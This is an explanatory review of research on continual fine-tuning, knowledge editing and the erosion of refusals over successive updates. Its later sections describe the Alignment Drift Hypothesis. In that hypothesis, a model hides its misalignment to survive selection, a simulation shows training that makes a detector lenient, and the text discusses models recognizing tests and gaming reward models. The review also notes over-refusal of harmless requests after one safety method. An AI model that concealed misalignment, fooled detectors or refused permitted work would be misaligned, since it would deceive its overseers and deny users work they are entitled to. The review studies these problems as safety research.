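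To separate the contributions, they tested all 16 combinations of the four components and averaged the gain from adding each one. The data anchor added 9 to 19 points, merged LoRA 6 to 21, and the function anchor 4 to 6. SI added about 6 points on the two natural-language datasets and nothing measurable on the random symbols. The data anchor and merged LoRA also reinforced each other. On the real questions, their separate gains over plain fine-tuning sum to 13.9 points, but the combination gained 46.9.

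The function anchor was less useful, and sometimes harmful, when the data anchor was already present. On the real questions, adding it to the data anchor and merged LoRA lowered retention from 48.2% to 39.0%. The data anchor already protects the old answers directly by comparing the two models on old material. The function anchor compares them on new questions, which mostly pushes the new model to keep the answers it gave before it learned the task.

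### A penalty on entries that no longer mean the same thing

The weight anchors have a particular problem with merged LoRA. Zhang and colleagues store an importance value and a reference value for each entry of A and B. After a merge, the code applies them to the same positions in the new pair, although those entries may now affect the model differently. The penalty also pulls the new pair toward the reference values, which come from the old pair. If the new pair reached those values, the model would receive the previous task's correction a second time.

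On the random symbols, this mismatch may have stopped the model from learning. With SI, the function anchor and merged LoRA, accuracy just after each task averaged 95.0% but varied by 8 points between seeds, because learning failed in only some runs. On the natural-language datasets, the same combination learned well, and SI improved retention despite the mismatch. Converting the penalty correctly would require importance values for pairs of entries, which neither SI nor online EWC stores.

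Online EWC alone also learned poorly, reaching 86.0% just after each task on the random symbols and 89.2% on the invented facts. Zhang and colleagues blame merging for this failure too, but they list the method as not using merged LoRA. A likelier cause is stiffness, since they used no decay. The method still forgot nearly everything, so the penalty was strong enough to hinder learning but protected the wrong weights. They also fixed the strengths of both weight anchors in advance but searched over several settings for the other two methods, which may have put the weight anchors at a disadvantage.

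Almost all the other methods learned nearly every answer at first. Plain fine-tuning averaged 96% to 98% just after each task, so its final score of 1% is due to forgetting.

### How quickly the answers faded

Zhang and colleagues measured a memory's half-life, the number of later tasks after which average accuracy falls below half its initial value. The half-life was one or two tasks with plain fine-tuning and 4 to 11 with the best single method. With all three anchors and merged LoRA, it was 19 tasks on the random symbols and 32 on the other two datasets. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) uses a simplified model of training to derive a result similar to that for plain fine-tuning: new text eventually determines all of the model's factual knowledge, and old facts are lost suddenly.

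The final average of 34.9% does not show how much retention differed between recent and old tasks. On the invented facts, the full combination retained 96.3% of the last ten tasks and 65.5% of the last fifty. Since the average over all 100 tasks was 41.8%, the first fifty must have averaged about 18%. The same calculation gives about 16% for the real questions and zero for the random symbols. Early tasks therefore ended well below the average, even though they declined gradually.

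Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a short sequence can predict the outcome of a long one. They started with 90 configurations, kept the best 45 after 10 tasks, 23 after 20 and 10 after 50, and trained only those 10 to the end. This took 28% of the computing needed to run every configuration for 100 tasks. They then retrained 17 combinations of methods from the start, with the tasks in a different order. The ranking after 10 tasks was close to the final one, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95, where 1 means identical order. Methods moved about 1.4 places on average and five at most.

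The cooking game was less encouraging, because EWC's stiffening was barely visible in the first ten kitchens. In the memorization experiments, the methods differed mainly in how fast they forgot, which is already visible within ten tasks. Even a correct ranking doesn't predict how much a model will retain. On the random symbols, the configuration that won the search scored 23.4% during the search but 18.5% when retrained, partly because picking the best of many noisy results favours lucky ones.

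### What the memorization runs did to general ability

The base model averaged 69.4% on four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. After 100 tasks on the invented facts or the real questions, the strongest combinations with merged LoRA averaged about 13%. After the random symbols, they averaged below 8%, and accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

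Zhang and colleagues also tried O-LoRA, which keeps each task's correction separate and discourages overlap between them. It changed retention of the answers by only −3.3 to +1.6 points. It preserved more general ability, averaging 26.8% after the invented facts and 28.8% after the real questions, but the model still lost more than 40 points. Its storage also grows with every task.

The data anchor probably gave little protection because the replayed sequences, which the previous model wrote, did not require the model to keep solving long mathematics problems. Every sequence started with the symbol that marks training examples, so most would have looked like short questions with answers.

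Replay can protect a model's general ability if the replayed text represents that ability. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a KL penalty on replayed text led to less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA. The model's own samples worked as well as real pretraining text, and training the model to reproduce the replayed text worked almost as well as the penalty. Forgetting also depended on model capacity, dataset size and learning rates, so replay does not remove the other causes.

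### Eleven years of web text

Continual pretraining updates a model with large amounts of general text instead of small sets of answers. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built the *TiC-LM* benchmark from 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on the first month, then updated them 113 times, each time starting from the previous month's model. In the larger runs, the first month supplied 110 billion tokens and each later update about 2.9 billion.

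One study tested two penalties, Learning without Forgetting (LwF) and EWC, both anchored to the previous month's model. It compared them with replay, which mixes stored text from earlier months into each update, and with a learning rate that starts lower each month.

The table gives results for the 3-billion-weight model. The first two columns show the difference in the logarithm of perplexity between this model and one trained on all the months at once. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a negative figure is better than the comparison model, and 0.082 means that perplexity is 8.5% higher. General ability is the average accuracy on 22 standard tasks after the last update.

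| Method | Older months | Current month | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain monthly training | 0.082 | −0.011 | 49.6% |
| LwF | 0.082 | −0.011 | 49.6% |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 49.0% |
| Learning rate lowered each month | 0.058 | −0.002 | 48.8% |
| Replay, half of each update | 0.007 | 0.007 | 50.1% |
| Both replay and lowered learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 49.3% |
| New model trained from scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 50.6% |

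EWC reduced forgetting by a third, but lowering the learning rate reduced it almost as much and hurt performance on the current month less. LwF performed the same as no penalty. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on only the first ten months, when the model had little to forget. They may therefore have chosen a penalty too weak to have an effect over the full sequence, as happened with LwF on images.

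Replay reduced forgetting by more than 90%. Combined with the lowered learning rate, it roughly matched models retrained from scratch every two years while using 2.6 times less compute. Replaying every month in equal amounts worked slightly better on old text but much worse on new text, because by the end the current month made up less than 1% of the data in each update.

Without replay, forgetting became significant after a few years of updates, and the average perplexity over all months stopped improving. The larger model forgot slightly less than the one with 1 billion weights. In the plain training runs with 220 billion tokens in total, their gaps on older months were 0.072 and 0.079, respectively.

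The model's general ability did not decline, scoring 48.5% after the first month and 49.6% after 113 plain updates. The model also retained factual knowledge from Wikipedia without replay, and it often did best on a given month's facts years after it had trained on that month's pages. Web pages repeat most facts, so later updates trained the model on them again.

On documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, plain training did best and EWC did worst. The gap on the current version was −0.002 for plain training, 0.032 for replay and 0.069 for EWC. PyTorch does not appear in text from before 2016, and EWC's penalty, which preserves the model's old weights, slows learning of the new subject.

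*Replay on Demand* (2026) compares the current model's loss on old text with the original pretrained model's loss on the same text, and replays more when the gap widens. Models trained this way forgot substantially less than models that continued pretraining without replay. The original model is a fixed reference for measuring forgetting, while the weights remain free to move. The method can detect only forgetting that raises the loss on its replay text.

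### Rewriting thousands of single facts

Knowledge editing changes one fact at a time without ordinary fine-tuning. In a common family of methods, a developer first locates the layers that supply a fact. A matrix W in such a layer maps a key k, a vector that represents the subject, to a value v, a vector that helps produce the answer. The developer searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer, then uses a formula to change W so that it maps the key to that value while its outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

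Each edit changes the matrix as little as possible from the state earlier edits left it in, so the reference point moves with every edit. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, applied 10,000 edits in batches of 100 to models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They tracked the norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries), which rose with every batch. In Llama-3-8B, the norm ended at more than ten times its original value with the editing method MEMIT, and at twice its original value with AlphaEdit, which avoids directions that pretrained knowledge uses.

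A larger matrix produces larger output vectors. The model adds up the vectors from all its layers, so the edited layers come to dominate the sum. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, the five edited layers accounted for 85% of the total length of these vectors, and one layer's share had risen from 1% to almost 40%. This dominance helps each edit succeed by overriding the rest of the network, but the model loses abilities that depend on the other layers.

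Gupta and colleagues also found that the editing methods made new facts implausibly certain. Llama-3-8B gave facts it had learned in pretraining an average probability of 49%, but gave edited facts 75% to 99%, depending on the method. The researchers stopped the search for a value as soon as the new answer became the most probable, and added a uniform penalty on the change to W. With both modifications, general ability stayed near its original level through 10,000 edits.

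Their formula gives the original matrix as the anchor of this penalty. If that meant the matrix before any editing, each batch would erase the previous ones, as in the one-weight model. But 88.8% of the edits passed the test at the end, whereas a collapsed model passes about half by chance. The anchor was therefore presumably the matrix as it stood before each batch. An anchor that moves with each batch sets no limit on growth, although 100 batches may be too few for that to show.

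### Why the growth feeds on itself

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, analysed the simplest form of the edit, which makes the smallest possible change to W that sends the key k to the new value. The squared norm of W then changes by exactly

(‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

where v_old is the value that the key produced before the edit. The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In their measurements, the new values were longer on average, and the gap increased in proportion to the squared norm of W. A larger matrix leads to longer new values, which enlarge the matrix further, so the growth is roughly exponential.

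If each edit raises the squared norm by 0.1%, the norm is 1.6 times its original value after 1,000 edits, 2.7 times after 2,000, and 12 times after 5,000, though no single edit looks dangerous. Limiting the size of each edit doesn't stop this feedback loop, because the new value can still grow with the matrix.

Their remedy rescales each new value to a standard length, measured once on the original model. This reverses the loop, because a matrix that has grown too large produces old values longer than the standard, so the next edit shrinks it. In their test of about 20,000 single edits on Llama-3-8B, 1% of the edits in one dataset worked at the end with MEMIT alone, compared with 93% with rescaling.

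Rescaling did not prevent all side effects. On another dataset, 98% of the edits passed, but the score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged fell from 89.8% to 60.4%. Rescaling limits how large the matrix becomes without controlling which old outputs change.

### A collapse between 1,000 and 2,000 edits

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to a Llama-3-8B model in 20 rounds of 100. The model's general ability and the success of the edits remained stable for about ten rounds, then fell rapidly and had almost disappeared by round 20.

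To find the damage, researchers split each edited matrix into input-output mappings ordered by strength. The strongest mappings, which made up 5% of the total strength, recovered about 63% of the model's performance on general language tasks. Random changes to these mappings did serious harm, while changes of equal size to the weakest did almost none. During editing, the directions of the strongest mappings gradually rotated until they were almost perpendicular to the original ones.

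The similarity between the strong parts of the original and edited matrices stayed high until about round 15, five rounds after performance had begun to fall, so a developer who monitored only that similarity would have been warned too late. It is also unclear from the timing whether the rotation started the collapse or followed from it. But removing the part of each edit that lay along the original matrix's strongest directions kept edits working in sequences of up to 20,000. Because these protected directions stay the same throughout, they act as a fixed anchor on a small part of the weights.

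### Three rates of growth

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, proved upper bounds on the norm of the edited matrix for three kinds of editor. If the editor ignores past edits, the bound grows in proportion to the number of edits. If past edits add to the penalty, as old tasks do in EWC, the bound grows with the logarithm of that number. If the editor reproduces the result of solving all the edits jointly from the original weights, the bound stays constant.

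A single weight shows where the three rates come from. Suppose every edit applies a push of 1 in the same direction, and preserving pretrained knowledge counts as much as ten edits. The table gives the total change in the weight.

| Number of edits | Past edits ignored | Past edits add to the penalty | Joint solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

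For quadratic losses, EWC's growing penalty also reproduces joint training, but only if each task has a fixed target. Sequential editors compute the target by adding a correction to the current model's output, so the target can include another full correction after earlier edits have already moved the weight. The new method computes every target from a stored copy of the original model and subtracts the change earlier edits have already made. It stores only that copy and a running total of the keys, with no examples. Apart from rounding errors, the result matches the joint solution exactly if the developer edits one layer, or several layers whose targets don't depend on each other.

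In tests with 10,000 single edits on models of up to 8 billion weights, editors that ignored past edits usually failed within a few hundred edits. When MEMIT's penalty also included past edits, the norm jumped at around 6,000 edits, and general ability and edit success fell sharply. That jump is faster than logarithmic growth but doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that the requested pushes stay below a fixed size. In a model close to collapse, the pushes grow with the weights.

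*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) is more favourable to editors that include past edits in the calculation. It derives a self-reinforcing effect in which successive updates become nearly perpendicular and the norm stays stable. The jump at 6,000 edits suggests that this effect can fail in long sequences.

With the joint solution, Qwen3-8B's performance declined slowly. Edit success fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The norm of the first edited layer rose by about 25% over the same period and was still rising at the end, so the model had not completely stabilized.

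### Steady and sudden decline

The experiments differ in what the researchers measured, and in the material of each update, as much as in the penalty.

| Sequence | Weights in model | Updates | Anchor | Measured | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of answers, all anchors and merged LoRA | 4 billion | 100 | Previous model | Memorized answers | Gradual, half-life of 19 to 32 tasks |
| Months of web text, plain or penalized | 3 billion | 113 | Previous month's model, where penalized | Prediction of old text | Gradual, over years of text |
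| MEMIT, past edits ignored | 8 billion | 20 rounds of 100 edits | Current matrix | Edited facts and general ability | Sudden, after about 1,000 edits |
| MEMIT, past edits added to penalty | Up to 8 billion | 10,000 edits | Current matrix | Edited facts and general ability | Sudden, near 6,000 edits |
| Joint solution | 8 billion | 10,000 edits | Original matrix | Edited facts and general ability | Gradual and slight |

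Models kept their general ability through 113 updates on web text but lost it over 100 updates on short answers. Each month of web text contained billions of varied tokens, which exercised most of the model's skills again, whereas a set of 100 answers exercised almost none of them. Repeated fine-tuning on narrow data is therefore closer to the memorization experiments, and the web-text results don't show that it preserves general ability.

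Zhang and colleagues tested general ability only after the last task, so their results don't show whether it declined gradually or suddenly. Even repeated tests can easily miss a sudden failure if they are far apart. Gupta and colleagues tested general ability every 1,000 edits, an interval in which a model edited with MEMIT can go from nearly normal to useless.

In the editing experiments, the logarithm of the weight norm rose almost linearly with the number of edits before the sudden failure. A developer could therefore have fitted a line while the model still worked and estimated when the norm would reach a level at which other models had failed. Nobody has shown a similarly regular warning sign for ordinary fine-tuning, which spreads its changes over many more weights.

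## Refusal and other safety behaviour over successive fine-tunes

The studies of long sequences of language-model updates measured memory and general ability, but none tested whether the model still refused harmful requests. The studies that do test refusals cover one to five updates.

### One harmless update

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal accuracy fell by up to 30% after training on a few thousand examples from ordinary instruction datasets.

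More recent models have the same weakness. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on correct answers to 6,000 medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 19 percentage points. The rate for Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, fell by 31 points with reasoning switched off and 9 points with it on. Kaplan used only 35 harmful requests, so the 9-point fall could be noise, and the 19-point fall is about the smallest that the test can reliably detect.

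How much safety a model loses depends heavily on the new dataset. Alssum and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it once on either school mathematics, film review sentiment, or programming. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer. The last column gives accuracy on the mathematics problems.

| Method | Attacks succeed after mathematics | After film reviews | After programming | Mathematics accuracy |
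|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| Penalty on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

EWC prevented only a third of the damage from mathematics, and it cut the programming score from 20.7% to 8.5%. Learning without Forgetting, which here penalized changes in the last hidden layer on the new task's examples, protected refusals well until the new data included many harmful examples. Attacks succeeded only 2.7% of the time when a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, but 55.6% of the time when a fifth was. The penalty on stored safety examples held the rate to 3.5% with a fifth of the data harmful, but it made the model over-cautious. With a tenth harmful, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared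 with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

These experiments include only one task after safety training, so they cannot show how losses add up over several fine-tunes. But the last method would extend naturally to a longer sequence, because a developer could use the safety-trained model's scores on a few hundred examples as a fixed reference in every later update.

### From three updates to five

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code, with 5,000 examples per subject. They later extended the Llama sequence to finance and science. Their safety score averages three percentages: the refusal rate on 200 harmful requests, the share of truthful answers on a test of common falsehoods, and 100 minus a score for social bias.

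The SafeAnchor method uses Fisher information from 500 safety examples to find the directions in the LoRA weights that matter most to safety, about eight per layer. During training, it removes most of the new task's gradient along those directions. It also adds a KL penalty on the safety examples, anchored to the previous checkpoint, so the anchor moves with each update. After each update, it compares the refusal rate with the original model's, which is a fixed reference, and retrains on safety examples if the rate has fallen more than 5% below it.

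The table gives the Llama model's safety score after each update, averaged over five random seeds. SafeGrad is an earlier method that removes only the part of the task gradient that conflicts with safety. "Safety data mixed in" means safety examples made up 10% of every dataset.

| Method | Start | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
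| Safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor performed about as well as ordinary LoRA on the tasks. After three updates, the average score on the three subjects was 61.4 with SafeAnchor and 62.7 with ordinary LoRA, up from 38.2 before any fine-tuning. After five updates, it was 58.9 with SafeAnchor and 57.8 with ordinary LoRA. On Mistral, the safety score fell from 88.7 to 82.6 over three updates with SafeAnchor and to 39.2 with ordinary LoRA.

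EWC did much worse than SafeAnchor, ending at 52.1 on Llama after three updates. This is expected, since its Fisher penalty only weakly protects rare and confident behaviour. Guo, Wu and Yiu added SafeAnchor's parts one at a time. Removing gradient components along the safety directions raised the final score from about 44 to 82.4, the KL penalty added 1.3 points, and the check with retraining added 1.5. When the safety directions were not recomputed after each update, the otherwise complete method reached only 80.1, which suggests that the directions become outdated within three updates.

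Refusals make up a third of the safety score, so losing them completely would lower it by at most 33 points. Ordinary LoRA lost 66.5 points over five updates, so truthfulness or bias must also have become much worse. This may be why mixing in safety data helped so little, since examples of refusals probably would not protect the other two parts of the score.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The retraining threshold, 86.83, is 95% of the starting score. After the code update, retraining occurred in two of the five runs and raised their average to 89.0. If the other three runs were above the threshold, the average over all five was at least 87.7, but the table shows 85.2. The later averages, 83.4 and 81.6, are also below the threshold, although retraining was supposed to bring scores back above it. The check may measure only refusals, which could explain the discrepancy,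 but Guo, Wu and Yiu derive the threshold from the combined score.

### Whether each update costs more than the last

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score by 13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points in the first three updates, so the damage seemed to be accelerating, but the next two updates lowered it by 10.9 and 7.8 points. Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute the slowdown to a floor, because the model still refuses about 20% of harmful requests however much it is weakened. The subjects could also explain the pattern, since each appears at only one position in the sequence. When the researchers tried all six orders of the first three subjects, ordinary LoRA always ended between 40.5 and 44.9, so the total loss hardly depends on the order. Separating the effect of position from that of subject would require the scores after each step in every order.

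With SafeAnchor, the score fell by 1.6, 2.7, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.8 points over five updates. This is equally consistent with losing a constant number of points per update and with losing a constant 2.2% of the remaining score. Over five updates, the two curves differ by less than 0.2 points, while each average has a standard error of about 0.45. After 20 updates, the score would be 52 with a constant point loss and 58 with a constant percentage loss. After 50, it would be zero and 29, respectively. Five updates are too few to tell which pattern is right, or whether safety would level off or collapse instead.

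*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* gives a reason to expect safety losses to add up steadily. It builds on evidence that aligned models tend to return toward their pre-trained behaviour during fine-tuning. If every harmless dataset has this effect, even updates on unrelated subjects partly move the model in the same direction, and that part of their drift accumulates without cancelling out.

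The study tested three models on a sequence of four datasets: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Its method keeps the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. Examples with large gradients mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, whereas aligned models tend to write long ones. Training on these examples moved the model's predictions closer to those of the pre-trained model.

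The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the four checkpoints.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty toward the aligned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Random fifth of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Fifth with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

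Based on the results with random selection, training on less data explains only part of the benefit. Choosing examples by gradient size also kept average task accuracy about the same or improved it, with 60.9% on Qwen2.5 (59.1% with ordinary fine-tuning), 46.4% on Llama (46.5%) and 58.1% on Qwen3 (54.2%). Training took about 1.5 times as long. The KL penalty hardly reduced attack success on any model, so penalizing distance from the aligned model does not by itself preserve refusals.

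These averages do not show how the loss develops. A steady rate of 40% gives the same average as a rise from 10% to 70% in equal steps. Dataset order also mattered far more here than in the SafeAnchor experiments. When general instructions stayed first but the other three datasets were rearranged, average attack success on Llama with the random fifth was 7.8% in one order and 15.5% in another, compared with 31.9% in the original order. Part of the difference arises because an average over checkpoints counts early damage several times and damage from the last dataset only once.

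A small drop in refusals can also hide a larger loss of safety margin. Peng and colleagues (2024) found that random changes to an aligned model's weights barely affect its refusals until the changes reach a boundary, beyond which safety collapses abruptly. In the sample-selection study, a single update on moderate-gradient examples of general instructions raised attack success on Qwen2.5 only from 2.1% to 5.8%, but shrank the margin by 17%. If later updates shrink it at a similar rate, refusals could seem almost stable for several updates and then fail suddenly, which extrapolating from the refusal rate alone would not predict.

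### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

A long chain of updates may also produce misalignment that the developer's tests cannot detect. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025), Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal proposed the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications. Under the hypothesis, this happens even if developers select the modifications for alignment, as long as their measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable.

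One argument that repeated changes tend to erode alignment borrows from thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room is in an unusual state, and random molecular motion spreads its heat. An aligned model is also in an unusual state, so random changes to its weights or memory are more likely to make it misaligned than to keep it aligned. A burner can keep the pot warm, but only until the fuel runs out. Clymer and colleagues suggest that selecting for alignment with a fixed measure also works only for so long. Developers already see this with reward models. A language model trained against the same one for too long learns to write answers that score well without being good.

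They then raise a problem with their own argument. A misaligned model has to hide its misalignment to survive selection, and that is an unusual state too. Drift would favour hidden misalignment only if there were some asymmetry between the two states. The counting argument supplies one, provided that three claims are true:

- Covertly misaligned models that perform as well as aligned ones occupy a much larger region of weight space.
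- Paths of low loss connect the two regions, since otherwise training would push a drifting model back.
- After many training steps, a model is more likely to end up in a larger region, wherever it started.

Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims. A strong enough fixed anchor, which holds the weights near their starting point, would undermine the third claim, but a moving anchor would not.

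One simulation explored how fast drift might be in a population of 10,000 agents that all start aligned. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and its misalignment is either detectable or undetectable. After every step, the simulation removes the detectably misaligned agents and replaces them with aligned agents whose probability of misalignment and detectability come from the current population.

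In this simulation, alignment falls in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps lowers it by about the same amount. This happens because agents that drift quickly tend to disappear early. After 10 steps, most of the remaining agents need more than 10 steps to drift, and after 100 steps, most need more than 100. If each doubling lowered alignment by two percentage points, 1,000 steps would lower it by about 20, while a loss of two points at every step would leave nothing after 50.

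This slowdown depends on the starting population. When that population has fewer agents that rarely drift, much more undetectable misalignment builds up before the rate falls. The simulation also assumes that the developer selects among many agents, whereas a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes one model has no slow-drifting alternatives. In the SafeAnchor experiments, the model lost 16.8 points under ordinary fine-tuning between the first and second updates and 28.8 between the second and fourth. A logarithmic decline would have made the two losses equal.

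A second simulation shows how training against a detector can weaken it. The simulation represents a model with four numbers: its capability, its alignment, and the bias and noise of a detector that measures its alignment. Small random nudges occasionally lower the alignment. When the detector flags a problem, training raises the alignment a little but also makes the detector a little more lenient. Measured alignment stays close to perfect while actual alignment falls. Alignment no longer dropped to zero when Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for making the detector lenient, which could arise, for example, if fooling the detector damages representations that the model needs for other work.

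The researchers conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained to be honest or harmless, yet its written reasoning looked mostly benign. Most of the misalignment they had seen resembled characters from the pre-training text or behaviour that rewards had directly reinforced. They also fine-tuned two models on neutral instructions and tested whether the models would choose illegal or power-seeking actions. The larger one, Llama-3-70B, hardly changed, while GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so. Neither result fits steady drift, and the researchers call the experiment inconclusive. They still think the hypothesis could hold for more capable systems, which may be better at hiding misalignment and may be modified many more times.

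One commenter on the post objected to its assumption that powerful AI will start out aligned and only need protection from later changes. The commenter argued that breaking a model's fine-tuning should return it toward its pre-trained behaviour, which would be incoherent rather than driven by new goals. If training on task completion made a model pursue bad goals coherently, the commenter thought the cause would be the training objective, not drift. The sample-selection results support the claim that models return toward pre-trained behaviour, since the models that lost the most safety also moved closest to the pre-trained predictions.

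Another commenter suspected that misalignment depends on a model's capability, not on how long its developer fine-tunes it. The number of updates clearly affected the ordinary safety test results in the SafeAnchor experiments, because the starting model was the same throughout. Those tests do not measure covert goals, so they do not answer the commenter's objection to the hypothesis itself. A third commenter concluded from the second simulation that a good detector is one that a misaligned model can evade only by becoming less capable.

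Roe and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a long chain of selected modifications. In their continued preference training, traits grew from cycle to cycle, but the researchers had deliberately used data that favoured each trait.

### Measuring drift from the original model

Kaplan's instrument measures changes in a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. The first of its three sets has 30 questions on whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task needs, and the second has 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings. The third set contains the 35 harmful requests.

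A separate language model labels each answer as aligned or not. Drift is the difference, in percentage points, between the changed model's share of aligned answers and a reference model's. Both models answer the same questions. The error bars come from resampling whole questions, because answers to six wordings of one question are not independent.

Kaplan first measured how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. Forty model configurations each answered every question twice. On the resource questions, the average difference between the two sets of answers was 0.6 points, and the typical size of the difference was about 3 points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for two of the 40 configurations, as expected by chance. When the scoring model labeled the answers a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Scoring accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, and most of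 the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better scorer.

The table gives the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time, in percentage points, for three of Kaplan's comparisons.

| Comparison | Seeking resources | Accepting oversight | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful training data against none | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
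| Qwen, reasoning off, correct advice against the original model | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama, correct advice against the original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Halving any of these numbers takes four times as many questions. A developer would need about 540 harmful requests, instead of 35, to detect a 5-point fall in Llama's refusals.

Kaplan tested single fine-tunes, but the same figures show why a developer with a chain of updates should compare each version with the original. Suppose each update lowers the aligned rate by one point and the smallest detectable drift is 3.2 points. A comparison with the previous version then detects the change only about one time in seven, but the total drift from the original passes 3.2 points at the fourth update. Adding up the separate comparisons is less precise than comparing with the original directly. If each comparison uses fresh answers, the sum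 of 100 has ten times the error of one direct comparison.

Testing after every update also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a developer making 1,750 updates a year would get about 88 of them even if the model never changed. Reducing the chance of any false alarm over the year to 5% raises the smallest detectable drift from 3.2 to about 5.7 points.

To measure how much refusal a model loses over a chain of harmless updates, a developer has to compare each version with the original model. For its main comparisons, Kaplan used a copy of the model fine-tuned on correct advice, to isolate the effect of harmful content. This subtracts the effect of fine-tuning itself, including the falls of 19 and 31 points in refusals. The developer also has to run the original again alongside each new version, because the same model's readings differed by up to 3 points between server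 instances.

A single overall score can hide drift in individual behaviours. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, harmful training changed the overall aligned rate by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for declining extra resources fell by about 18 points.

Kaplan's most surprising result was that a few hundred tokens of reasoning could hide most of the change caused by harmful training data. When three quarters of the medical advice in the training data was harmful, Qwen's aligned rate on the resource questions fell by 1.2 points with reasoning on and by 30.4 points with it off. A developer who tests only with reasoning on could therefore approve successive updates without noticing that the model's underlying disposition is changing.

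Readings of the model's internal activations detected the change, but they also responded to harmless training. Training on correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading without making its behaviour less aligned, and this shift was about twice the additional shift from harmful content.

The instrument would probably not detect the hidden misalignment that Clymer and colleagues describe if the model could recognize a test. Kaplan's questions look like tests, and two AI judges gave them an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from one. The model drifted no more or less on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others, which is reassuring about drift that a model does not try to hide. Kaplan did not test a model that conceals its drift.
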